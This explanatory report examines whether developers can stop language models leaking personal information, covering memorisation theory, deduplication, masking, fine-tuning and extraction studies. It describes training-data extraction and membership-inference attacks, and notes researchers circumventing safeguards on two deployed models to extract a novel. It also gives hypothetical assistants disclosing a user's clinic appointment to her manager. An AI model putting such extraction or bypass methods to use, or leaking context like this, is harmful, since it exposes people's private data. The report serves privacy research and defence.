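# Can developers stop large language models from leaking private information?

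## What counts as a privacy leak from a language model?

A privacy leak happens when a large language model's output reveals personal information to someone who should not have it. Personal information is information that relates to an identifiable person, such as a phone number, a diagnosis or a home address. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, much of it from the public web, and this writing contains personal information. Users supply more when they type about their lives into a chat window. Whether developers can stop leaks depends first on how a model comes to hold information.

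### How a model holds information

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a token as a character, a word or a piece of a word. The model takes a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The training software compares each prediction with the token that came next in the text and adjusts the model slightly to make that token more probable. Training thus reduces the sum of −log p(next token | the tokens before it) over the training text. A stranger's phone number in that text counts towards the sum in the same way as the capital of France.

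The software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it outputs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first and largest stage of training exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, such as a hospital's notes or a company's support emails.

Once people start using the model, its weights normally stay fixed, and the context becomes a second source of information. The context is everything the model receives while it works, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, documents, web pages and stored notes about the user. The model calculates each new token from the weights and the context, adds it to the text and repeats, so every reply draws only on these two sources.

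The context is ordinary text that an engineer with access to the system can read, but the weights are harder to interpret. In a database, a programmer creates a field for phone numbers, and a search can find each entry again. Nobody enters a phone number into a model's weights, and they have no field for one. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers many times, and whatever the model retains about a person is spread across them in a form that no one chose. King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, observe that it is difficult to work out how a single piece of training data affected the weights. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

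### Three routes to exposure

A model can repeat its training data. Suppose a plumber posted his home number on a forum and later deleted the post. If the training data included a copy of the page, a chatbot could give that number to someone looking for a plumber years after the deletion. Researchers use "memorisation" for the encoding of specific training text in a model's weights, and "extraction" for getting the model to output that text. Brown and colleagues describe an attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that recovered a real person's full name, address and phone number.

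A model can also leak private information from its context. For example, a woman might ask an assistant with access to her calendar to decline a meeting, and the assistant might email her manager that she has an appointment at a cancer clinic. This can happen even if the model's weights contain no information about her. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes another example, in which a chatbot with stored notes about its user reads private details aloud in voice mode while other people can hear.

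A model can leak a private fact by inferring it, even if nobody has written it down, which leaves the developer no text to delete. Suppose a man posts under a false name about his tram line, the weather and a school reunion. Each remark is harmless on its own, but a model given all of them may output a likely city, an age and, with enough posts, a name. King and Saade list the identity of pseudonymous writers, sexual orientation and political views among the inferences that models can support.

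Mireshghallah and Li divide the field more finely, into five kinds of incident, based partly on whether the model acts as a data store, an agent, an inference engine or a search engine, or has no direct part. In their search-engine case, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a comment in a web page's code. Pet names are often answers to password-recovery questions. The name was already technically public, but the tool made it easier to find. For a developer, this is more like inference than memorisation, because cleaning the training data would not have prevented it.

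Of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 that Mireshghallah and Li reviewed, 92 per cent dealt with memorised training data or with protecting chat transcripts from exposure. Less than 8 per cent dealt with agents that disclose their context, the inference of private information, or the gathering of scattered facts. Mireshghallah and Li conclude that the field focuses on the wrong risks. Their count cannot show which kind of leak harms the most people, but it does explain why there is so much more evidence on memorisation than on the rest.

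It can be hard to tell from a model's output which route a leak took. King and Saade point out that a model which outputs a true fact about someone may have inferred it from demographic patterns, or from what other people wrote, without having memorised anything. The person exposed may not care which happened, but the developer needs to know because the remedies differ.

### Ordinary breaches

Many news stories about AI and privacy are about something other than a leak from the model. A rough test is to imagine that a human clerk had typed the replies instead of the model. If the same information would still have escaped, the fault lies in the storage or the website rather than the model.

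The AI service 302.ai failed in this way when it left 17.6 million files exposed, as Abdullahi reported in October 2026 in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026). More than 144,000 of them were chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), though nobody had confirmed malicious access. "Share" buttons have also exposed chats. Mireshghallah and Li cite more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok that became searchable online after users shared them by link. In July 2026 the same thing happened to hundreds of conversations with Claude, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *Скандал із приватністю* (2026). Anthropic replied that users decide whether to create such links. The button warned that anyone with the link could read the chat but did not mention search engines.

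Private information can also leak less visibly, through web trackers on chatbot sites. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, typed prepared questions into 42 chatbot sites and searched the outgoing web traffic for them. They asked the 25 general-purpose sites one question about the weather and one about finding a dentist, and asked the education, legal and health sites questions suited to their field. Twenty-one sites sent the title of the conversation to outside tracking companies, and nine sent the user's words verbatim. Titles leak because chatbot sites generate a short one for each conversation and use it as the page title, which advertising scripts routinely collect. On a health chatbot, that title can summarize the user's symptoms. Of the 13 general-purpose sites that leaked conversations, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker. Developers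 can remove the trackers by updating the site, without changing the model, as the developers of ChatGPT and Grok had done before the follow-up tests.

Ordinary breaches matter, and they may well expose more people than models do. But conventional security and web engineering can deal with them, and they don't involve the question of what a model contains. The same data can still be exposed in both ways. King and Saade cite their own finding that six major American developers use customers' chats for further training by default, so a conversation stored in a company's logs can end up in a model's weights.

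### When a flow of information is a violation

The most influential account of what "somebody who should not have it" means is contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of information and technology, introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). The theory defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, meaning flow that follows the norms of the setting the information came from. In an example from Bit by Bit's *6.6.3 Privacy*, most people would not mind their doctor sending their records to another doctor but would object if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company.

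Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) defines a privacy norm by five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", or the terms on which the information is shared (such as in confidence or under legal compulsion). Changing any one of these can turn a proper flow of information into a violation. For example, a clinic's assistant can properly tell a patient's driver, "She has an appointment at the cancer clinic on Tuesday", if the patient asked for a driver, but emailing the same sentence to her manager would be a leak.

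Nissenbaum objects to the obvious alternative, defining privacy as secrecy, because social life depends on disclosure. That definition would be far easier to test, but it would count every disclosure as a loss of privacy that some other benefit has to outweigh, even when tenants show landlords their finances or taxpayers report their earnings. The objection matters in practice for language models, because an assistant that never passed on anything personal could not book a doctor's appointment.

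Contextual integrity also has limits. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) acknowledges that norms do not cover every flow, so some cases have no settled answer. Inferences are especially hard to judge. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms that govern simple data are sufficient for what others infer from it. A man who lets strangers read about his tram line has not agreed to let them work out his address. The text also often omits the context in which information was shared. Brown and colleagues imagine that Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob then tells Charlie and asks Alice about custody of the children. Deleting all of Alice's messages would leave her secret in Bob's, and a reader who does not know them could not tell from the wording of his question that it is private.

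General-purpose models make this worse because they handle tasks with different privacy norms, such as grammar homework and legal trouble, whereas a program built for one hospital task can have that hospital's norms built in. Ganesh, More and colleagues argue in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) that, for this reason, no single tool for protecting users' prompts can suit every use. Recognising the right norm may also not be enough to prevent leaks. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026), researchers could distinguish proper from improper flows of information almost perfectly using models' internal activity, yet the models leaked private information in up to 42 per cent of test scenarios.

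Experiments therefore tend to count something simpler, such as exact copies of training text. This count includes harmless text, such as a company's published phone number, and misses reworded leaks, such as a paraphrase of the news about Alice's divorce.

### What "prevent" could mean

In the weakest sense, preventing leaks means reducing the number that occur in tests. The developer takes a fixed set of prompts, counts the leaks before and after some change, and reports the drop. If 3,000 prompts drawn at random produce no leaks, the true rate for prompts of that kind is probably below about one in 1,000 (with 95 per cent confidence), but a service that answers 100 million such prompts a day could still leak up to 100,000 times a day. This estimate applies only to prompts that resemble the test set.

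A stronger claim is that a determined attacker who knew about the protection and looked for ways around it found no leak. This claim is about the worst prompt the attacker can find, rather than the average one. The result depends on the attacker's skill, time and access, since someone with a copy of the weights can try far more than someone typing into a chat window. Brown and colleagues stress that attacks improve, so they consider a model that resists today's methods to be at low risk for now, but not shown to preserve privacy.

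The strongest claim is a proven bound, a mathematical limit on what any attack can achieve under stated assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of. The best-known example is differential privacy, which limits how much any one unit of training data can change the trained model. A bound can still allow some leakage, and it can be too loose to be useful. It also protects only what its terms describe. If the unit is a single document and forty people have written about the same secret, the guarantee for the secret is weaker than the guarantee for each document.

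A mitigation is a measure that lowers the risk of a leak. Passing tests and withstanding attacks are evidence that a mitigation works, but only a proven bound is a guarantee.

### Why the inside of the model seems to matter

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity corresponding to Texas, followed by activity corresponding to Austin. When they replaced the Texas activity with the pattern for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the intermediate step produced the answer. However, the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human effort. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey describes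 how the same team has since made full understanding less of a priority and turned towards safety work with nearer-term results.

Suppose a woman asks a company to confirm that it holds no information about her. An employee can search a database for her name, and an empty result settles the matter for that database. The employee can also try ten thousand prompts on a language model, but if her details never appear, the company has learned only that those prompts did not reveal them. Without a way to read the model's weights, the company cannot confirm that they contain nothing about her.

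This is why not understanding a model's internals seems to threaten the stronger kinds of prevention. An attacker may find a prompt that triggers a computation the developer did not know about. A proof about what a model can output, if it is based on the finished weights, would appear to need a full account of how the model produces output, which nobody has. But the proof could instead be based on the procedure that set the weights, or on the information the model received.

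## Why do models memorise personal details, and does cleaning the data stop it?

Models memorise personal details because training rewards correct predictions of the training text, and some strings are impossible to predict without storing them. Cleaning the data reduces memorisation but doesn't stop it. Detectors miss some personal details, and copies that differ by a few words have much of the same effect on memorisation as exact ones.

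### What training rewards

Suppose the training text contains "call Dave on", followed by a ten-digit phone number. A model that has learned only that digits come next can do no better than give each possible digit a probability of one in ten. Training reduces the loss, which is the sum of −log₂ p over the text, where p is the probability the model gives to what actually comes next. Each digit therefore adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the whole number adds about 33 bits. If the model memorises the number, it gives every correct digit a probability close to 1, and the loss on the number falls almost to zero. Learning grammar lowers the loss on millions of sentences at once, but no other text helps predict Dave's number, so the model can remove those 33 bits only by storing the digits.

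*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) points out that this process, taken to its limit, would make the model memorise every record. Developers don't want that, because they judge a model by how well it predicts new text, where Dave's number will probably never appear. However, there is a theoretical argument that a model can get worse if it learns only the general patterns and ignores the one-off details.

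### The long tail

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) considers programs that learn to label examples. Such a program might learn from 50,000 photographs, each labelled "bird" or "not a bird". One of them shows a kakapo, a flightless green parrot that looks unlike any other bird in the collection. Real collections have a few common categories and a long tail of rare ones, many of which appear only once, as the kakapo does here.

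The program can't label kakapos reliably without an example. If about one in 50,000 future photographs shows a kakapo, memorising that this odd green animal is a bird is useful. But the collection also has a single photograph of a carnival costume labelled "bird", and memorising that label is useless because nothing like it will ever appear again. With only one example of each, the program can't distinguish the kind that will recur from the kind that won't, so it has to memorise both or risk mislabelling kakapos. Getting one rare category wrong hardly matters, but a long tail has so many rare categories that the errors add up.

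Feldman's main result puts a price on this:

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples the program gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the chance that a new example belongs to a particular category, given that the category appeared exactly once in training. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 possible categories, in which the second most common category is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 per cent of the examples are then the only one in their category, and τ₁ is about 0.47 divided by 50,000. With ten labels to choose from, a program that doesn't memorise these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible program, whose error rate is about 15 per cent.

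Some practical evidence supports this. Feldman cites classifiers for photographs of house numbers that scored 92.8 per cent with ordinary training and 82.7 per cent with a method that prevents them from memorising individual labels. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts the 2022 results as further support.

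However, Feldman's argument is about memorising labels, while a privacy leak usually involves the content of the training examples. A program that has memorised the label "bird" for one photograph has not necessarily stored the photograph.

### When a model has to store irrelevant details

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) extended the argument to the content of training examples in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* They designed simple tasks and proved that any learning method that comes close to the best possible accuracy on these tasks must store nearly all the information in many of its training examples.

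One task is a simplified version of next-token prediction. Each category has its own long string of random bits. In training, the learner sees the beginning of a category's string, cut off at a random point. In the test, it gets another beginning from the same category, cut off somewhere else, and has to predict the next bit. The question could be about any position, so a learner that has seen the category only once needs to keep the whole fragment. For this version, Brown, Bun and colleagues prove that the learner must store at least

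(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε)) bits

where d is the length of the full string, (d + 1)/2 is roughly the average length of a fragment, and ε is how far the learner's error rate is above the best possible one. The function h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty of a biased coin. If the learner is within one percentage point of the best error rate, h(0.02) is about 0.14, so it still has to store about 86 per cent of the fragment.

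Another task shows how a learner comes to memorise irrelevant details. Each category fixes a few features of its examples, and the rest are random. From a single example, the learner can't tell which features define the category, so it has to store them all, even though most are noise. With many examples per category, it could identify the defining features and discard the rest. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for examples made up of many yes-or-no features, when only one training example is relevant to the question.

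These proofs apply to any learning method and any kind of model, so memorisation is not just a quirk of neural networks that better engineering could remove. But they don't show that a language model has to memorise phone numbers to work well. The proofs depend on the learner being unable to tell useful details from irrelevant ones, and phone numbers are often easy to recognise. A model that treated every phone number as unpredictable would predict new text almost as well, except where the same number came up again. A patient's forum post about a very rare disease is a harder case, because the model may learn about the disease from the same details that identify the patient.

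The proofs also assume that knowing about one category tells the learner nothing about another, which Brown, Bun and colleagues call a significant simplification for language. According to the 2025 survey, it is unclear how far such results carry over to typical datasets. The proofs also concern what information the weights contain, not whether an attacker could extract it in a reasonable time.

### Repetition, model size and prompt length

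The best-known measurements of what raises memorisation come from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The researchers studied the GPT-Neo models, whose training data is public. They gave each model the start of a passage from that data and checked whether it output the next 50 tokens exactly. Their main sample deliberately included many heavily repeated passages, so its percentages are useful for comparisons but are a poor guide to memorisation of ordinary text.

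A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages completed by 19 percentage points. Models rarely completed passages with only a few copies in the training data, and the rate rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. The rate also rose with prompt length. The largest model, with 6 billion weights, completed 33 per cent of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65 per cent after 450. A developer who tests a model only with short prompts will miss much of what it has memorised.

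Carlini and colleagues tested whether larger models are just better at guessing by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent. Most of the difference must come from memorisation.

These models are tiny by current standards, but later studies mostly find the same pattern. In *Shared Path* (2025), a study of multilingual models, a version with 13 billion weights reproduced 1.56 per cent of the test passages exactly, against 0.32 per cent for a version with 1.3 billion. In another family of models, the largest version memorised less than a smaller one. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews many more studies in which larger models memorised more, and did so earlier in training.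 It lists the reason as an open question.

### How much a model can hold

A model's size also limits how much it can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by training small models on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorising them. They measured memorisation as the information in the strings minus the information still needed to reconstruct them using the model. As they added more strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

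A model with 8 billion weights could therefore hold 8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is about one bit for every 520 tokens, roughly a page of text, so the model can't have stored most of its training text word for word.

The figure of 3.6 bits per weight depends on the test. Morris and colleagues got about 3.8 when they stored each weight with twice as many bits, and they cite an earlier estimate of around 2. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 when models had to memorise random labels. At any of these figures, an 8-billion-weight model would have far too little room to store all its training text.

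But this does little to protect personal information, because personal details are short. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so 3.6 gigabytes could hold about 870 million of them if the model stored nothing else. Models also don't divide their capacity evenly. When Morris and colleagues trained a small model on English web text with every duplicate removed, it memorised the passages with the rarest words most strongly. Seventeen of the twenty most memorised passages included text in other languages, and the model could reproduce one line of Japanese from a single token. So a model can memorise a string because it is rare, even if it appears only once, and names and account numbers are often rare.

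### Removing duplicates

Deleting repeated text from the training data reduces memorisation. Xiong and colleagues cite an experiment in which models output ten times as much memorised text when their developers had not removed duplicates. Developers commonly delete near-duplicate documents, and some also delete any run of 50 or more tokens that appears verbatim elsewhere in the data.

Exact matching misses a lot. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) tested whether altered copies of a text also help a model to memorise it. They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens, known as canaries, and flipped a coin to decide whether each would go into the training data along with several altered copies. After training, they used the model's output probabilities to work out which canaries were in its training data, a test called membership inference.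 Finally, they calculated how many exact copies would have made the test equally successful.

An altered copy with 10 per cent of its text changed had 60 to 80 per cent of the effect of an exact copy, depending on the kind of change. With half of its tokens replaced, a copy still had 13 to 19 per cent of the effect. Shilov and colleagues call this "mosaic memory", because the model pieces a passage together from fragments. When they cut a canary into blocks of 20 tokens and put ten random tokens between the blocks, each copy still had 70 per cent of the effect. Paraphrases had 13 to 34 per cent, and those that reused more of the original wording had more. The models seem to have memorised mainly the wording rather than the meaning. But the four models were small and had been through their main training before the experiment, and Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that larger models trained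 from scratch may behave differently.

Near-copies are also common. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a public training set of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. For passages with about 1,000 exact copies, they found an average of about 4,000 more copies that differed by no more than 14 edits, and over 20,000 that differed by no more than 50. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes that change little except the name. Deleting exact repeats of 50-token runs would still have left about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits of each passage. These passages were repeated unusually often, so an average sentence will have far fewer near-copies.

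A lot of personal information appears in this kind of text. The same name and phone number may appear at the bottom of thousands of different emails, and the exact-match rule doesn't remove them because a signature is usually much shorter than 50 tokens. Ntumba (2026), in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, gives the example of several colleagues on a confidential project who ask a chatbot for help, one with an email, one with slides and one with talking points. Their prompts are different enough to pass a duplicate filter, but if the developer trains on them, the model may memorise what they have in common.

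A looser filter would catch more near-copies, but it would need more computing power and delete more useful text. A model may also output a passage word for word even if the training data contains no exact copy of it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* describes models that complete passages exactly even though a search for overlapping text does not find them in the training data.

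### Masking personal information

Developers can also remove personal details from the training text, which is called scrubbing or masking. A detector, usually a smaller language model, marks the names, addresses and numbers, and software replaces each one with a blank or a general label such as "name".

The key measure of a detector is its recall, the share of real personal details that it finds. Lukas and colleagues cite a recall of 97 per cent for names and 80 per cent for care-unit numbers in clinical records. At 80 per cent, a detector would leave 200,000 of every million care-unit numbers unmasked. Those figures are several years old and newer detectors may well do better, but web-scale training data is so large that even small error rates matter. A detector with 99.9 per cent recall would still miss a million details out of a billion.

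Some personal information is hard to recognise. Gender, birth date and postal code together identify between 63 and 87 per cent of people in the United States, according to research that Lukas and colleagues cite, although none of the three identifies anyone by itself. They add that no publicly available detector at the time could mark details such as a description of a person's appearance. A detector might mask the name in a news story but leave the phrase "the village's only female pilot". Masking every such phrase would require judging who could recognise the person, and would remove much of what makes the text useful for training.

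Lukas and colleagues compared masking with a form of differential privacy that adds noise during training. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare providers. They sampled about 4 million tokens from each model and counted how many personal details from the fine-tuning data appeared, excluding any that GPT-2 already produced before fine-tuning. From one of the larger versions, fine-tuned without protection, they recovered 23 per cent of the details in the court cases, 7 per cent in the emails and 14 per cent in the reviews. With noise, these shares fell to 3, 2 and 7 per cent. Masking made the model's predictions worse by about as much as noise did.

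Noise protects a secret less well when many texts repeat it. Masking can remove the secret from all of them if the detector finds it each time, but it leaves any details the detector misses unprotected. These different weaknesses are a reason to use both methods. The experiment probably understates the total leakage, because Lukas and colleagues relied on automatic detectors to decide what counted as a personal detail.

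Masking and removing duplicates both change the text before training, so a developer can use them without understanding how the model works internally. They reduce the risk of leaks but don't rule it out. A developer can use a sample to estimate the share of personal details a detector catches, but that estimate doesn't put an upper limit on what the model will memorise from the details left behind.

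### The onion effect

Removing some records can also increase the risk to others. In 2022, Carlini and other researchers described an "onion effect" in image classifiers. When they removed the layer of training examples most exposed to membership inference and retrained the classifier, some examples that had been safe became exposed.

One likely reason is that removing some records can make others unusual. Suppose three patients in a dataset have the same rare disease, and a hospital deletes the two most revealing records. The third patient's record is now the only example of the disease, and Feldman's argument for memorisation applies to such records.

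*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at OpenAI, found that adding records to the training data can also expose existing ones. The researchers fine-tuned an open model with 20 billion weights on bank customers' questions, mixed with artificial records that each contained a secret four-digit code. They then ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model assigned them. When every artificial record appeared four times in training, the correct code typically ranked around 970th. When the training data also included artificial records repeated many more times, the correct code for a record that appeared four times typically ranked first. An experiment with a model that reads images gave a similar result, even though the original records stayed exactly the same.

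This result implies that deleting heavily repeated secrets would make the remaining ones safer, but the onion effect suggests that deleting exposed records can put others at risk. A developer can't easily predict which effect will be stronger, so it makes sense to repeat the privacy tests after each round of cleaning, both on the records that caused concern and on those that remain.

### Fine-tuning on private records

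Companies often fine-tune models on material that is much more sensitive than web pages. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the format of these records can matter more than how often they appear. In this type of fine-tuning, each example has an input and a desired reply, and the model is trained only to predict the reply.

If a customer's message includes a reference code and the reply repeats it, the model can learn to copy the code from the message instead of memorising it. When the researchers hid the codes from the input during testing, the model ranked the correct ones little better than chance, even after each record had appeared 64 times in training. When they instead blanked out the code in the training input and left it in the reply, the model had nothing to copy and had to memorise it. The correct code then typically ranked first after 16 appearances.

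This suggests that a company that masks account numbers in its customers' messages but not in its employees' replies could make the model memorise more of them than masking nothing would. The experiments used artificial codes, so the size of the effect on real records is uncertain, but a company can avoid the problem by masking the numbers in both the messages and the replies.

How strongly a model retains a code also depends on when the code appears during fine-tuning. Codes that appeared near the end left the strongest trace when the software adjusted the weights by equally large steps throughout, but the weakest when the steps became smaller towards the end, as they do in many training runs. A company could therefore place its most sensitive records where the model retains least, though this would only lower the risk.

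Memorisation also depends on which weights developers adjust. In one comparison that Xiong and colleagues review, it was highest when developers changed only the last part of the model, and lower when they added small new components and trained those instead. Later training doesn't reliably remove what a model has memorised. Models kept most of the code they had memorised during fine-tuning, even after a further stage in which human ratings shaped their answers. Fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to output personal information from its original training data, so a company that fine-tunes a model may cause it to leak information that was never in the company's own records.

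The safest option is to keep private records out of training. Ntumba notes that when a business contract rules out training on customers' data, the model cannot memorise that data during training, although it still receives the data in its context.

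## How much personal information can be extracted from models?

Researchers have extracted real email addresses, phone numbers and almost entire novels from language models, but they disagree about how often personal details leak. In each of three studies from 2026, the model that leaked most reproduced about 1, 15 and 21 per cent of the email addresses tested, respectively. These figures are hard to compare because the studies used different models, made different numbers of tries and revealed different amounts of information in their prompts.

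### The standard test

Researchers usually measure extraction with the test that Carlini and colleagues used on GPT-Neo. The model receives 50 tokens (about 38 words) of its training text and has to output the next 50 exactly. Google and Meta have reported results from this kind of test when releasing models.

The test normally uses greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable next token. The same prompt then always gives the same answer, so one try is enough. Chatbots usually pick at random among the probable tokens, favouring the more probable ones, so their answers differ between tries.

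Greedy decoding, which always picks the token the model ranks as most likely, can miss text that the model has memorised. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia, an open model whose training data is public. Pythia ranked the correct token first 36 times in a row, but then ranked the correct token second. Greedy decoding therefore picked a wrong token, and the rest of the output drifted from the original. When tokens were instead picked at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, each try had a 16.2 per cent chance of producing the whole passage.

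### Repeated tries

If a string has probability p of appearing in each try, the chance that it appears at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a woman's phone number appears in 0.1 per cent of a chatbot's answers to a certain prompt. A tester who tries the prompt once will almost certainly miss it. In 1,000 tries, the number has about a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and in 3,000 tries the chance is 95 per cent. Hayes and colleagues point out that an attacker can often check a phone number or credit card number by other means, so the wrong answers do little to protect her.

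Researchers can calculate p without running the prompt thousands of times by feeding the model the true text and multiplying together the probabilities it gives to each correct token. Hayes and colleagues did this for 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which were part of Pythia's training data. With greedy decoding, a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion weights reproduced 1.3 per cent of the endings. With random choice and unlimited tries, the share rose to 9.04 per cent. For a version with 12 billion weights, the two figures were 3.07 and 16.07 per cent.

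The single-try test can also overstate what an ordinary user will see. With the smaller model, the greedy test extracted 1.3 per cent of endings. It took more than 17 tries before the same share of endings each had an even chance of appearing. Limiting the number of tries therefore gives some protection.

Tests that count only exact matches also miss passages that a model reproduces with small changes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, another open model, on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia. By the standard test, 0.61 per cent of them were extractable. Counting every passage with at least a one in 1,000 chance of appearing raised this to 1.42 per cent, and allowing up to five small edits raised it to at least 2.57 per cent. Near-matches matter for information such as a medical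 history, which is just as revealing with a comma missing, but less for a phone number, which is wrong if one digit changes.

### Memorisation or a good guess?

A model can also output training text it has not memorised, because some text is easy to predict. In the extreme case, the prompt contains a sentence and asks the model to repeat it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should run the same test on similar text the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training. Only a result above this baseline is evidence of memorisation.

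In a test of OLMo 2, the model reproduced the 10-token endings of 7.54 per cent of passages from its training data. The baseline was 1.84 per cent, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were no better than guesses. With 50-token endings, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, so hardly any of the matches could be guesses.

They also re-examined an earlier method, which searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. The method had made one model output a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also made the same model output a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The method therefore can't show that the model memorised the Gretzky line, though the model may well have done so.

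The problem matters for personal information because email addresses and phone numbers are much shorter than 50 tokens. Even so, a random ten-digit number is almost impossible to guess, while an email address made of someone's first and last names is easy to guess once the prompt contains the name.

### From GPT-2 to whole novels

In 2021, Carlini and other researchers gave GPT-2 snippets of web text and got it to output passages of its training data word for word, including a real person's contact details. GPT-2 only continued text, and OpenAI had not trained it to refuse requests.

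ChatGPT had such training, but in 2023 Nasr and other researchers extracted training text from it using prompts unrelated to that text. Because OpenAI had not published the training data, they counted only runs of at least 50 tokens that matched a large collection of text the company had probably used. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

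In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four deployed models, starting each time from the book's first sentence or two. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. They recovered 95.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. They had to circumvent safeguards for Claude and GPT-4.1 but not for the other two. The main part of the extraction cost about $120 for Claude and $2.44 for Gemini.

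Most of the other experiments recovered 10 per cent of the book or less. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract a novel published after all four models were trained, and recovered none of it. They used different settings for each model, so the results don't show which one memorises most.

These results show that a deployed model can output very long passages of memorised text, but they are weak evidence about whether any one person's details can be extracted. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model was already known to have memorised heavily. Repetition also strengthens memorisation, and the web contains many copies of popular novels and quotations from them, whereas a plumber's home number may appear on only one page.

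Even among books, the amount memorised varies widely. In their study of baselines, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, on books in its training data. They found evidence that the version with 70 billion weights had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. For another book, *Killer Instinct*, only one short passage passed their test for memorisation.

### How often do email addresses and phone numbers leak?

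In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier research has greatly exaggerated the risk. They collected names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from the public training data of three multilingual models. They gave each model the 100 tokens that came before each address or number. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, reproduced 1.08 per cent of the email addresses and 0.23 per cent of the phone numbers.

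Luo and colleagues then measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt, using the longest run of characters that the two shared. On average, this run covered 90 per cent of the email addresses that the model reproduced and 50 per cent of those it missed. When they kept only the prompts that contained less than half of the address, the model reproduced almost none of the addresses. Many of the phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed from them by only one or two digits.

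A second test gave the models a person's name or other details and asked for that person's email address or phone number. The largest model produced the right email address in 0.06 per cent of cases. About four in five of the recovered addresses were Gmail accounts, mostly in common formats based on the person's name. The models could also work out addresses that had never been in their training data if the prompt contained enough information.

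In a third test, Luo and colleagues prompted the models for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone. About 0.3 per cent of the largest model's output was real, which came to 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers. The researchers call this negligible, and some of the email addresses were generic ones beginning with "info" or "service". But if the phone numbers are private, the leak would still affect many people.

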